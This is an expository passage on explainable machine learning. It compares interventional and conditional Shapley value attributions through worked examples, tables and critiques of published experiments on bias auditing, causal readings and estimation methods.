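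Chen and colleagues suggest using this to look for bias. A lender might remove a sensitive feature from a linear model, but the model may still depend on it indirectly through correlated features. A conditional attribution for the removed feature would reveal that dependence. They add that a plain correlation analysis can find such stand-ins too. The formula for an unused feature's credit, $\frac{\rho}{2}\beta_1 x_2$, supports their caution because it multiplies a correlation in the data by another feature's coefficient, and the two factors are easier to interpret separately. A large credit for BMI could come from a moderate correlation with a feature that has a large coefficient, or from a close correlation with one that has a much smaller coefficient.

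## The case for the interventional version

One group of researchers considers it a mistake to give BMI credit in a model that never received BMI. They want to explain what a model does with its inputs, and their method, which is older than SHAP, is to change the inputs and observe the output.

### Replacing inputs at random

*Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (Datta, Sen and Zick, 2016) describes a hypothetical program that helps a moving company decide whom to hire. Its inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated with each other and with the hiring decisions. Which one the program relies on matters legally, because the company may be able to defend selection by lifting ability as a business necessity. Correlations can't settle this, so the analyst changes the records. The program approves 20% of women. When he replaces every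 woman's gender entry with a random one, the number of approvals stays the same. When he does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. He concludes that lifting ability has more influence than gender on the program's decisions about women.

Datta and colleagues define the influence of a set of inputs as the change in some quantity, such as the outcome for one person, when random draws replace those inputs. For more than half of the 19,537 people in a census dataset, no single replacement could change a classifier's prediction, so they replace sets of inputs and combine the results with the Shapley value. A coalition is a set of replaced inputs in their game and a set of known inputs in $v_{\text{int}}$. For a single person's prediction, the two games still give the same Shapley values, because replacing inputs one by one produces the same averages as making them known in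 the reverse order.

Sundararajan and Najmi describe this method as drawing each replaced input separately from its own distribution. The definition that Datta and colleagues give for sets draws the replaced inputs jointly, which can change the total to be divided. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, $f = x_1 x_2$, and half of the cases are $(0,0)$ and half are $(1,1)$. The average prediction is 1/2, but separate draws would give 1/4, so the attributions at $(1,1)$ sum to 1/2 with joint draws and 3/4 with separate ones. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated the variant with separate draws the clearest, but its attributions can sum to the wrong total.

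Datta and colleagues also trained four types of classifier on census data about income and on survey data about arrests, once with gender as an input and once without. Removing gender changed the correlation between gender and the predictions by at most 0.013 in the eight comparisons. For logistic regression on the income data, the correlation fell from 0.218 to 0.215, while the influence of gender under random replacement fell from 0.036 to zero. The influence is zero by definition when the program doesn't read gender, but the measures of association were too similar to show whether a classifier used it. Conditional Shapley values, which Datta and colleagues did not test, have the same problem because they also give credit to inputs that the program never reads.

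Datta and colleagues give an example that shows why this matters to the person being classified. A classifier trained on the arrest data gave a positive prediction for a man with no history of drug use. Race, age and gender had the most influence on the result. Because their method breaks the correlation between race and the other inputs, they could conclude that the classifier was using race itself.

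### Setting the inputs of a program

Janzing and colleagues write that the 2016 paper contains all the ideas in theirs, at least implicitly. They add a derivation based on causal diagrams and use it to argue against Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition.

It starts with an ordinary causal problem. Suppose that a hidden common cause $Z$ influences three variables $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, and that these three influence $Y$. Anyone who observes a high value of $X_1$ learns something about $Z$, and so about $X_2$ and $X_3$. The average of $Y$ among cases with $X_1 = x_1$ therefore mixes the effect of $X_1$ with the effects of the other two. To isolate the effect of $X_1$, we have to imagine setting it by hand, which Judea Pearl's theory of causation writes as $do(X_1 = x_1)$. In this diagram the result is

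$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_1 = x_1)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_1, x_2, x_3]\; p(x_2, x_3)\; dx_2\, dx_3.$$

The weights $p(x_2, x_3)$ do not depend on $x_1$, because setting $X_1$ by hand gives no information about $Z$. $X_2$ and $X_3$ remain correlated, because we have not intervened on either of them.

The argument about prediction programs applies the same reasoning, but first separates a person's real features from the numbers that someone feeds to the program. Janzing and colleagues write $\tilde X_j$ for the real feature and $X_j$ for the input. The steps are then:

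1. The real features may influence one another in any way, and we don't need to know how.
2. Each input $X_j$ normally takes its value from the real feature $\tilde X_j$. The inputs are therefore as correlated as the real features, but no input acts on another input.
3. The inputs alone cause the program's output, $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_M)$.
4. Setting the inputs in $S$ to fixed values $x_S$ cuts their connection to the real features. The other inputs still take their values from the real features, so their joint distribution stays as it was.

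It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. If a clerk types 90 kg into the weight field of a medical program, the number in the BMI field stays where it was. A person who really gained that weight would have a higher BMI, but the program has no access to the person.

The causation here runs only from the program's inputs to its output. Janzing and colleagues point out that $Y$ is the output of a technical system, not a property of the external world. Outside the program, the predicted quantity may even cause the features, as when a program predicts a disease from its symptoms.

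*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* and the 2022 survey by Chen and colleagues describe the interventional version as an intervention under a causal diagram with no links among the features. This diagram is true by construction for a program's input fields, although it would be false for people, whose weight affects their BMI. The analyst does have to be careful about where the program begins. If the software takes weight and height and calculates BMI itself, an explanation of the whole software has to let BMI change with the weight field. An explanation of only the model inside the software treats BMI as an input like any other.

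The four steps are hard to dispute, but they show only that the interventional value function measures the effect of setting inputs, not that an explanation has to measure this effect. Janzing and colleagues assume that it does when they call the interventional average the right notion of dropping a feature. Someone who wants to know what a feature reveals about the output can accept the derivation but not the conclusion. Sarpong and Commey summarize their position as recommending the interventional version for almost all use cases, which goes well beyond what the derivation supports. They also attach the condition that the features can be intervened on independently. A program always meets this condition because it accepts any row of numbers, including off-manifold inputs.

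Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, extends the argument to the conditional version. With two features, the conditional credit is the average of two causal accounts. In one, $x_1$ influences $x_2$ and gets the credit for everything we learn from it, $v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)$, while $x_2$ gets the rest. In the other, the roles are reversed. We can check this on the model $f = x_1$ with a correlation of 0.8 at the input $(1,1)$. The credits are 1 and 0 if $x_1$ influences $x_2$, and 0.2 and 0.8 if $x_2$ influences $x_1$. Their averages, 0.6 and 0.4, are the conditional attributions found earlier. Rozenfeld concludes that the conditional version turns correlations into causal links that do not exist, and reverses their direction depending on which feature comes first. He derives this for two features and states that it holds for any number.

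The arithmetic is correct, but the Shapley value only averages over the two possible orders, and readers need not treat an order as causal. Someone can take the 0.4 to mean that $x_2$ is informative about the output without making a causal claim. Rozenfeld's claim that the conditional version is "fundamentally flawed" depends on his premise that explainability is about causality. His objection is serious when people will read the explanation causally.

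### Properties of the game and of the model

A second criticism concerns the classical properties. They always hold for the game $v$, but most users want them to hold for the model $f$. Each property has the form "if the function behaves like this, then the attributions behave like that". Sundararajan and Najmi point out that $f$ may satisfy the condition while $v$ doesn't.

With the interventional version, the Dummy property guarantees zero attribution for any feature the model never uses. If the model never uses feature $i$, then for each random draw of the absent features, its output is the same whether $x_i$ has its known value or a drawn one. Averaging over the draws gives $v_{\text{int}}(S \cup \{i\}) = v_{\text{int}}(S)$ for every coalition $S$, so the attribution is zero. The conditional version does not guarantee this, as the earlier examples with an unused feature showed.

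Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate this with a data set that contains only three kinds of case, one of them extremely rare. They consider two models, $f_1 = y^2$ and $f_2 = x$.

| Case $(x, y)$ | How common | Output of $f_1$ | Output of $f_2$ | Sum of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,1)$ | almost half of the data | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $(1,2)$ | almost half of the data | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| $(5,5)$ | almost never | 25 | 5 | 30 |

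For the model $f_1 = y^2$ and the explained input $(5,5)$, the prediction is 25 and the average prediction is about 2.5, so the two features divide 22.5 between them. Every case with $x = 5$ also has $y = 5$, so knowing either feature is enough to know that the output is 25. The conditional version therefore gives each feature 11.25, although $f_1$ does not contain $x$. The interventional version gives 22.5 to $y$ and nothing to $x$.

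They found the same effect in real data on 442 diabetes patients with ten features. A linear model trained to predict how far the disease had progressed a year later used only BMI, blood pressure and one blood measurement. The conditional version also gave credit to the other seven features. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that this could mislead an analysis of fairness. If a model is forbidden to use a feature and doesn't use it, a conditional explanation could still make people believe that it does.

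Not everyone regards this as a failure. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) calls the disagreement the "indirect influence" debate. Adler and colleagues want a feature to get credit when it acts through others, while Merrick and Taly find it paradoxical to credit a feature whose value has no effect on the output. So the Dummy example counts against the conditional version only if one already thinks credit should go to the inputs a model reads.

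Sundararajan and Najmi also report that linearity fails. They explain $f_1$ as a function of $y$ alone, which gives $y$ a credit of 22.5, and $f_2$ as a function of $x$ alone, which gives $y$ nothing. Linearity would therefore give $y$ a credit of 22.5 for $f_1 + f_2$. But the prediction for $f_1 + f_2$ is 30 and the average is 3.5, so each feature gets half of 26.5, or 13.25.

The mismatch disappears if both features are on the list every time. Then $y$ gets 11.25 for $f_1$ and 2 for $f_2$, which add up to 13.25. The credits always add up this way when the features and the data stay the same, because the conditional average of a sum is the sum of the conditional averages, which makes conditional attributions linear in the model. The mismatch arose because the credit of $y$ depends on whether $x$ is on the list, just as the credits in the mortality model depended on whether BMI was.

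Sundararajan and Najmi saw large failures of linearity in conditional explanations of an ensemble of only two shallow trees on the diabetes data. An analyst who explains each tree with only the features that tree uses, and then adds up the results, will not get the conditional explanation of the ensemble. The interventional version gives the right sum, because unused features get zero whether or not they are included in the explanation.

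A further property, called demand monotonicity, is closer to what people expect of an explanation. If the model's output never falls when a feature rises, that feature's attribution should not fall either. The interventional version satisfies this, but the conditional version can violate it. For example, take the model $f = x_1 - 3x_2$ with a correlation of 0.8 between the features. Under the linear formula from the previous section, the conditional attribution of $x_1$ is −0.6 at $(1,1)$. At $(2,1)$ the prediction is higher by 1, but the attribution of $x_1$ falls to −0.8.

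### When every value is unique

Sundararajan and Najmi's other objection concerns the data. The most direct way to compute a conditional average is to take the rows that agree with the explained input on the known features and average the model's output over them. Suppose that each value of the explained input is unique, so that no other row shares even one of them. Then as soon as one feature is known, the only matching row is the explained input itself, and the average equals $f(x)$. Whichever feature comes first gets the whole difference between the prediction and the average prediction, and the later ones get nothing. Each feature is equally likely to come first, so all of them receive the same credit:

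$$\phi_i = \frac{f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]}{M}.$$

This happens whatever the model is. In the diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise to the measurements makes all values unique, and then BMI, which has the largest coefficient, gets the same credit as sex, which the model doesn't use. One remedy is to accept rows whose values are close to those of the input being explained. Sundararajan and Najmi tried tolerances of 0.1 and 0.2 standard deviations, got different attributions, and saw no clear way to choose the right tolerance.

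The obvious reply is that the fault lies in the estimator, not the definition. Chen and colleagues' survey treats matching rows as one way to estimate the conditional average, and an unreliable one. They say it becomes exact with unlimited data, which is true for features with a limited number of values, but a continuous measurement recorded with full precision would still match only itself. Other methods fit a model of the conditional distribution, or train a second model to reproduce the first one's predictions when some features are missing. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) sorts the methods into six classes. Under any reasonable model of the distribution, tiny measurement noise hardly changes what one feature implies about another, so it hardly changes the conditional attributions.

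The reply answers the sparsity objection but not the Dummy example. In the table with $y^2$, the probabilities are given, so nothing has to be estimated and the 11.25 for $x$ comes from the definition. Even with the reply, users of the conditional version have to choose an estimator. Different estimators give different attributions, and Chen and colleagues warn that they will generally be biased. With the interventional version, averaging over randomly chosen rows of background data gives an unbiased estimate without any model of how the features depend on one another.

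### The experiments of Janzing and colleagues

Janzing and colleagues backed their argument with experiments on linear models $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_j x_j$. Since

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

they took $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ to be the true attribution of feature $j$. They then measured how far the two kinds of Shapley value were from it, using Kernel SHAP for the interventional version and shapr for the conditional one.

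The first experiment used three Gaussian features. Each of its 1,000 runs used random covariances, a random input to explain and random coefficients, except that the first coefficient was always zero. A second version used ten features, with the first three coefficients set to zero. In both cases the interventional values came closer to the chosen truth, and they were most precise for the features with zero coefficients.

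For the second experiment, Janzing and colleagues used recordings from smartphone sensors worn by people doing everyday activities, with 561 features and 10,299 rows. In each of 1,000 runs, they picked four features at random and trained a linear model to predict the fourth from the other three. The models did not need to predict well, because the researchers only needed to read off their coefficients. The features are dependent, since the person's activity influences all of them. Here shapr had to estimate the conditional distribution by giving more weight to rows near the explained input. The conditional values were again further from $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$ than the interventional ones.

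But this "truth" is the interventional attribution itself, which has exactly this form in any linear model, so Kernel SHAP can differ from it only because of the background data. With 1,000 randomly drawn rows, the sample mean of a feature typically differs from the true mean by about 3% of a standard deviation, and the error in the attribution is this difference times the coefficient. The error is therefore zero when the coefficient is zero, which explains the precise results for those features.

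A conditional value would differ from this standard even if shapr computed it perfectly, because it includes the credit that correlation moves from one feature to another. In the smartphone experiment, the error also includes shapr's errors in estimating the distribution, and the comparison can't separate the two sources. Aas and colleagues had run the opposite test, with the exact conditional values as the truth, and Kernel SHAP did badly. Both experiments show how far apart the two versions are, but each favors the version used as its standard.

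The choice of standard still has some intuitive appeal. Each term in a linear model contains one feature, and most people who saw the formula would divide the prediction term by term. But Janzing and colleagues set out to defend this intuition, so the experiments illustrate their position without adding evidence for it.

### From the program to the world

People who read an explanation often want to know about the world as well as the model. An applicant may ask what would happen to her salary if she got another degree. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (Parafita, Garriga and colleagues, 2025) uses a model that predicts salary from age, education and seniority. Education influences seniority, but the interventional version draws seniority from the whole population whatever value it sets for education. Suppose the model adds \$2,000 per year of education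 and \$5,000 per level of seniority, and that one more year of education raises a person's seniority by 0.4 levels on average. Another year then raises salary by \$4,000 on average, half of it through promotion, but the interventional credit for education rises by only \$2,000.

The conditional version does not answer the applicant's question either. It accounts for the link between education and seniority, but knowing someone's education also changes their expected age, and as Parafita and colleagues remark, getting a degree does not change anyone's age. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) and Parafita and colleagues instead build $v$ from interventions on the real features. This requires a causal diagram of the world, which according to Chen and colleagues is unknown in the vast majority of applications. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) treats Janzing and colleagues'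 version as a special case of this approach where the diagram describes the program's inputs instead of the real features.

Without such a diagram, changing a model's inputs can still reveal something about real causes, but only under strict conditions. In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) worked out these conditions for a simpler measure than the Shapley value. They switch one feature between 0 and 1, hold the others fixed, and average the change in the prediction over the data. In general, we can't infer anything about causes from this average. A model that predicts drownings from ice cream sales will change its prediction when someone changes the sales figure, even though ice cream sales don't cause drownings.

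Their main theorem assumes that the features include every relevant variable and no effects of the outcome. It also assumes that the model exactly reproduces the probability of the outcome given the features, and that the independences in the data are the ones the causal diagram implies. Under these assumptions, the average change is nonzero only for features that directly cause the outcome. Once all the direct causes are known, the other features add no information about the outcome, so an exact model doesn't use them. If temperature is among the features, for example, such a model would not use ice cream sales. They also claim the converse, that every direct cause has a nonzero average, but this needs an extra condition, because a feature that raises the prediction in half of the cases and lowers it equally in the rest has an average of zero.

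Part of the theorem carries over to Shapley values, although Cheng and colleagues do not apply it to them. By the Dummy property, a nonzero interventional attribution means that the model uses the feature. Under the theorem's conditions the model uses only direct causes, so the feature must be a direct cause. This inference fails for the conditional version, which can give a nonzero attribution to a feature that the model does not use. The size of an interventional attribution needs more caution because, as the salary example showed, it leaves out effects that pass through other features.

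The conditions rarely hold in full, especially the one about unobserved variables. If a direct cause is missing from the data but one of its effects is among the features, the model will use the effect as a proxy, and changing that feature's value will change the prediction. Cheng and colleagues accept such proxies in place of the missing cause, but they consider a causal reading impossible if a missing direct cause has no cause or effect among the features.

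Cheng and colleagues tested this on simulated data from random causal diagrams with 40 to 80 variables, using logistic regression and random forests. Agreement between the true direct causes and the features with nonzero effects was close to 100% when nothing was hidden, between 84% and 99% when the hidden causes had stand-ins, and between 69% and 86% when they did not. The formula they print divides the size of the union of the two sets by the number of true causes, which could never give less than 100%. They presumably calculated the share of true causes that the method found. That share ignores features the method flagged by mistake, so the scores probably overstate its accuracy.

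Their insurance example is closer to what an analyst would face. The data come from a simulated network in which the cost of a claim depends directly on the damage to the car, the car's value and theft. Logistic regression and a random forest both predicted the cost with 98.6% accuracy. For the logistic regression, the six inputs with the largest effects all described damage or theft. For the random forest, inputs describing the severity of the accident, which influences the cost only through other variables, ranked fourth and fifth. Each ranking describes how its model uses the inputs. Only the logistic regression relied mainly on the real causes, which an analyst could not have learned from the equal accuracies.

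## The case for the conditional version

The argument for the conditional version starts with someone who wants to infer a model's prediction from a few facts about a case, rather than change the model's inputs. For example, a doctor who knows a patient's age and blood pressure can roughly guess the model's risk score before the laboratory results arrive.

### The best guess from what is known

Aas and colleagues want $v(S)$ to resemble the prediction $f(x)$ as closely as possible when we know only the features in $S$. They therefore treat it as a forecast of $f(x)$. If we forecast some number $c$, our expected squared error is

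$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(X)-c)^2 \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] = \operatorname{Var}\bigl(f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr) + \bigl(c - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]\bigr)^2.$$

The first term does not depend on $c$, and the second is zero only when $c$ is the conditional mean. So the conditional value function has the smallest squared error of any forecast of the model's output from the known features. With another measure of error, the best forecast would be another summary of the same conditional distribution. Aas and colleagues accept that the median, for example, may also be appropriate.

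The interventional value can be a very poor forecast of the model's output. Take the model $f = x_1 - 3x_2$ again, with standard normal features and a correlation of 0.8, and suppose we know only $x_1$. The interventional value is $x_1$, because $x_2$ averages zero. It misses the true output by $3x_2$, so its mean squared error is 9. Always guessing the average output of 0 would give an error of only 5.2. The conditional value is $-1.4x_1$, with an error of 3.24.

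This argument is convincing only if you want $v(S)$ to be a forecast. Janzing and colleagues want it to measure the effect of setting inputs, and for that purpose 9 is no worse than 3.24. But most people who hear that $v(S)$ is "the model's output when only these features are known" will probably expect something like a forecast, and Lundberg and Lee also defined it that way.

The choice can reverse an explanation in practice. Aas and colleagues trained a model to predict mortgage default from 28 features summarizing a year of customers' account balances and transactions. Kernel SHAP and a conditional estimate gave similar attributions to two features that were almost independent of the rest, but very different attributions to two that depended on many others. For one customer, the group of features that raised the predicted risk most in the conditional explanation lowered it most in the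 Kernel SHAP explanation.

Nobody knows the exact conditional values for these data. Aas and colleagues trusted their estimate because they had tested their methods in simulations where they could calculate the exact values. With ten skewed, dependent features, the average error of an attribution was 1.18 for Kernel SHAP and 0.20 for their best method. Here, as in their other simulations, they measured error against the conditional values, which they treated as the truth.

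### Inputs the model was never trained on

Kernel SHAP runs the model on inputs that splice the explained input with another row. With ten features, every one of the 1,024 coalitions requires such splices except the two in which no features or all features are known. When features are dependent, many of these splices are off-manifold. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives an example from census data, in which a splice can combine the marital status "never married" with the family relationship "husband".

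Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, consider this the clearest reason to avoid the interventional version. Training improves a model's outputs on the training data, but it does not control what the model does with a never-married husband. Two equally accurate models can give very different outputs for him, and neither output has been compared with a real outcome. Neural networks are known to behave erratically on data unlike their training data, and an interventional explanation averages over such outputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes the interventional version as respecting the model but not the data distribution.

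Frye and colleagues compare the two calculations on a network that recognizes handwritten digits with 98% accuracy. The interventional calculation replaces the pixels outside a coalition with pixels from another digit, and the resulting image often looks like neither digit. In this calculation, most of the credit came from coalitions that contained nearly all the pixels, because the network could recognize the digit only when few pixels had been replaced. In the conditional calculation, far fewer known pixels were enough for recognition.

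The conditional attributions traced the strokes of the digit, while the interventional ones were weaker and more scattered. This is weak evidence for the conditional version, since an explanation can look sensible without describing the network correctly. The coalition sizes are better evidence, because they show that most of the network's outputs on splices contained little information about the digit.

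### Different formulas, same predictions

If two features always have the same value, a model can use either one without changing its predictions. In the example from the first section, a binary feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second feature is its exact copy. The table compares three models on these features at the input $(1,1)$. All three give the same output for every input that can occur.

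| Model | Interventional attributions | Conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_2$ | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $x_1 + 1000(x_1 - x_2)$ | 500.5 and −500 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The third model contains a term that is zero whenever $x_1 = x_2$ and nonzero only for splices. Replacing 1000 with other numbers can produce any pair of interventional attributions that sums to 1/2. The conditional attributions stay the same because they depend only on the model's outputs for cases that occur.

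Frye and colleagues state this in general terms. If $n$ features all derive from a smaller number $d$ of underlying quantities, and there is little noise, then real cases satisfy $n-d$ equations. In our example, the equation is $x_1 - x_2 = 0$. Adding a multiple of the left-hand side of any such equation to any model input gives a different formula with the same predictions for real cases. The interventional explanation depends on which of these formulas training produced, while the conditional explanation is the same for all of them.

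The choice of value function matters when someone wants to know whether a model depends on a sensitive feature. If the other features determine a person's sex, a developer can rewrite the model to infer sex from them instead of reading the sex entry. The interventional attribution for sex is then zero, yet the new model gives every real person the same prediction as the old one.

In real data the other features rarely determine sex completely, so Frye and colleagues tested an approximate case. They used records of 49,000 people from the 1994 US census and trained a neural network to predict whether a person earned more than \$50,000 a year. A second network gave the same prediction for 98.5% of the data and was just as accurate on test cases. Averaged over the data, the interventional attribution for sex was zero for the second network but not for the first. The conditional attributions were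 similar for both.

The zero correctly describes how the second network handles the sex entry. But it would mislead an auditor who took it as evidence that this network treats men and women more equally than the first, since the predictions hardly changed. Datta and colleagues had found something similar when they removed gender from their classifiers. The two networks disagree on 1.5% of the data, so their bias need not be exactly equal. An auditor who had only the conditional attributions could not tell which network still used the sex entry.

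### When the model is perfect

Conditional attributions also have a direct relation to the outcome that the model predicts. Let $f_y(x)$ be the probability that the model gives to the label $y$, and suppose that it equals the true probability $p(y \mid x)$. Then the conditional value function is

$$v(S) = \sum_{x'_{\bar S}} p(x'_{\bar S} \mid x_S)\; p(y \mid x_S, x'_{\bar S}) = p(y \mid x_S).$$

The sum runs over all possible values of the absent features (for continuous features it is an integral) and weights each by its probability given the known features. By the law of total probability, the absent features drop out, leaving the probability of the label given the known features alone. The attribution of feature $i$ is therefore the average change in this probability when we learn $x_i$. The absent features do not drop out in this way with the weights $p(x'_{\bar S})$ of the interventional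 version.

Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data about drug use. They trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as ecstasy use. It was 82.2% accurate on test cases, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common answer. Because there were so few possible answers, many people shared the same values, so the researchers could compute the conditional averages directly from matching rows.

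For each person, they calculated the attributions for the probability that the forest gave to the true answer, then averaged these over the data. The averages show how much each feature contributes to the model's accuracy, measured as the average probability of the true answer. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of the features, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko had done in their early work, and used each forest's accuracy as the worth of its coalition. The Shapley values of this retraining game agreed with the conditional attributions of the single forest, but not with its interventional attributions or those of Tree SHAP, a fast algorithm for tree models.

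The retrained forests show what information each feature carries about LSD use, so the agreement means that one good model's conditional attributions can give the same information without training 1,023 more models. The model has to be good, because one that gave everyone the same probability would get zero for every feature, even though ecstasy use would still predict LSD use. The agreement is also a drawback for someone who wants to understand one particular model, because any other model that came close to the true probabilities would get nearly the same explanation.

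### Outliers with a known cause

The experiments that compare Kernel SHAP with shapr treat one of the two versions as the truth, and Frye and colleagues tried to avoid this. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. Each point had a hidden value of 0 or 1, and in 99% of the points every feature was a noisy measurement of that value. In the remaining 1%, the outliers, the first five features were measurements of the opposite value. An isolation forest, an algorithm for detecting unusual points, correctly identified all the outliers.

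We know why these points are unusual, so an explanation should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Frye and colleagues counted any other result as an error. A quarter of the interventional explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level, and two thirds were wrong at the highest (a standard deviation of 0.15). The conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

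The errors come from the splices. Suppose the switch is 1 and the known features are numbers 6 to 10, all of which are normal. The switch was 0 in half of the background rows, so half of the splices contain five ones and fifteen zeros, a mixture the forest classifies as an outlier. The calculation therefore produces outliers of its own, and the normal features that helped produce them get credit for the result.

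This experiment is better evidence than a comparison with either version's own values, because the standard comes from how the data were made. But it is a standard for explaining why the point is unusual in these data, so a defender of the interventional version could reply that the forest does give the mixtures high scores and that the attributions reflect this correctly. Most users of an outlier detector, though, will want to know what is odd about the flagged point.

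### Negative shares of accuracy

The average attributions from the drug experiment are easy to read as shares of the model's accuracy. With the interventional version this reading can fail even for a perfect model. Frye and colleagues demonstrate it with two features that one can think of as the severity of a disease and the intensity of its treatment. The following numbers are chosen for illustration. Half of the patients are severely ill. Of these, 90% get intensive treatment, compared with 10% of the others. The true probabilities of death are:

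| | Without intensive treatment | With intensive treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Mild disease | 20% | 10% |
| Severe disease | 90% | 80% |

A model that predicts with these probabilities gives the actual outcome a probability of 0.694 on average. Without any features, it would give 0.5, so the two features share the difference, 0.194.

| | Severity | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0.217 | −0.023 |
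| Conditional | 0.140 | 0.054 |

The interventional share of treatment is negative because treatment lowers the predicted risk of the people who get it, most of whom are severely ill and die. The number correctly describes the model, but someone who reads it as a share of accuracy would conclude that dropping the treatment feature would improve the model, when it would actually make the model less accurate. The conditional share is positive because treatment is evidence of severity when severity is unknown, and improves the forecast a little when severity is known. For a perfect model, the conditional shares can't be negative, because extra information can't make the best forecast worse on average.

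Frye and colleagues found the same pattern in measurements of abalone, a kind of sea snail. A neural network predicted with 78% accuracy whether an animal was older than the median age, using eight features, including three lengths and four weights that were closely correlated. One feature had a large negative interventional share, while the conditional shares were all positive.

### Two programs with the same explanation

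An explanation that is the same for all models with the same predictions cannot show how those models differ. Suppose two thermometers in a boiler always agree, and one controller uses the first while another uses the second. Both controllers get the same conditional attributions. If the first thermometer breaks, only the controller that uses it fails. An engineer would want to know in advance which controller that is, and only the interventional attributions contain that information.

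Frye and colleagues accept that conditional attributions measure a model's dependence on the information in each feature, not on the feature as an input, which is why these attributions give credit to features the model never uses. They reply that the two controllers behave identically on all the data, so they differ only in their algebra. If the data included cases with a broken thermometer, the features would no longer always agree, and the two controllers' conditional explanations of those cases would differ.

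The reply works for questions about the cases the data represent, but it does not answer the objection for the engineer, whose question is about a case that has not yet happened. The engineer needs to know about the same off-manifold behavior that makes interventional attributions unreliable for the outlier detector. It helps that the controllers are simple, because a neural network may respond as erratically to a broken sensor as to any other spliced input.

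Conditioning's protection against strange inputs is also limited. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* reports that someone can manipulate even accurately calculated conditional values by changing how the model behaves off the data manifold. This can happen when the explained input is itself very rare. In Sundararajan and Najmi's example, $(5,5)$ almost never occurs, and the conditional average for $x = 5$ depends only on the model's output there. Changing the model at that single point would alter the explanation while barely affecting the model's accuracy.

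### The cost of estimating the distribution

The other main objection is practical. Except when many rows match, as in the drug data, computing the conditional averages requires an estimate of how the features depend on one another, and a bad estimate can reintroduce the splices. Suppose that $x_1$ is standard normal and $x_2 = x_1^2$. Their correlation is zero, so a method that assumes a Gaussian distribution treats them as independent. It will draw values of $x_2$ regardless of $x_1$, including impossible negative ones.

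Regression avoids this particular problem. Since the conditional mean minimizes the squared error, we can train a second model to predict $f(x)$ from the features in $S$, using real rows and the first model's outputs on them. We never run the first model on an artificial input. If two models have the same outputs on those rows, the same regression method also gives the same estimates for both, though those estimates may be inaccurate.

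Frye and colleagues tried both a generative and a regression method. The generative method learns to produce plausible values for the absent features. The regression method trains one neural network for all coalitions, with a special value in place of each absent feature. They compared the two by the average squared difference between $f(x)$ and the estimate of $v(S)$, which is the forecasting error in Aas and colleagues' argument.

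| Data | Interventional | Generative | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 |
| Census | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 |
| Digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 |

The error cannot reach zero, because partial information does not fully determine the output. On the drug data, the exact conditional averages have an error of 0.0436. Any error above this minimum equals the average squared distance from the exact conditional values, which is about 0.0005 for regression, 0.0100 for the generative method and 0.0198 for the interventional values. Regression also needed about a tenth as many runs of the explained model. But its network must be retrained for each new model, while the generative method can be reused for all models that use the same data.

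On most data sets nobody knows the measure's minimum, so the measure can show which estimator is closer to the conditional values but not how much error is left. It also cannot help choose between the two versions, because it gives better scores to good forecasts and so favors the conditional version by definition.

Estimation errors are largest where the versions differ most. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* calculates 95% confidence intervals for conditional importance over a whole data set. In simulations with 500 cases and moderate correlations, most of the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. When two features had a correlation of 0.9, their intervals contained the true value only 73% and 68% of the time. More data did not fix this, although the estimates still approached the true values. The intervals also contained the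 true value too rarely, 80% and 88% of the time, when two features were linked most strongly at low values and the method assumed a Gaussian form of dependence.

The paper still defends the conditional version for people who want to know which features carry information about the prediction. It argues that the interventional version's off-manifold inputs are a real drawback for them. An estimate with some error may serve them better than a precise answer to a different question. However, they need to know how large the error is, which is less of a problem for users of the interventional version.

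### Estimators in recent work

Most recent estimators still either sample the absent features or use regression. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) takes the absent values from the training rows closest to the explained input on the known features. This method is simple, but it still combines values from different rows, and the combinations are realistic only if close neighbors exist. For time series such as heart recordings, *GRAIL* (2026) fills in the missing stretches with a Gaussian process, a statistical model of smooth curves, so that they fit the rest. *FW-Shapley* (2025) trains a single model on inputs with some features masked, much as Frye and colleagues did, and shows that the best possible model of this kind would reproduce the conditional averages.

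A single regression model for all coalitions has a lot to learn. According to *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, a training set of 1,000 rows and 8 features grows to 254,000 rows when every row appears once for each coalition. With 16 features, it grows to more than 65 million. Training a separate model for each coalition is usually more accurate but takes a long time.

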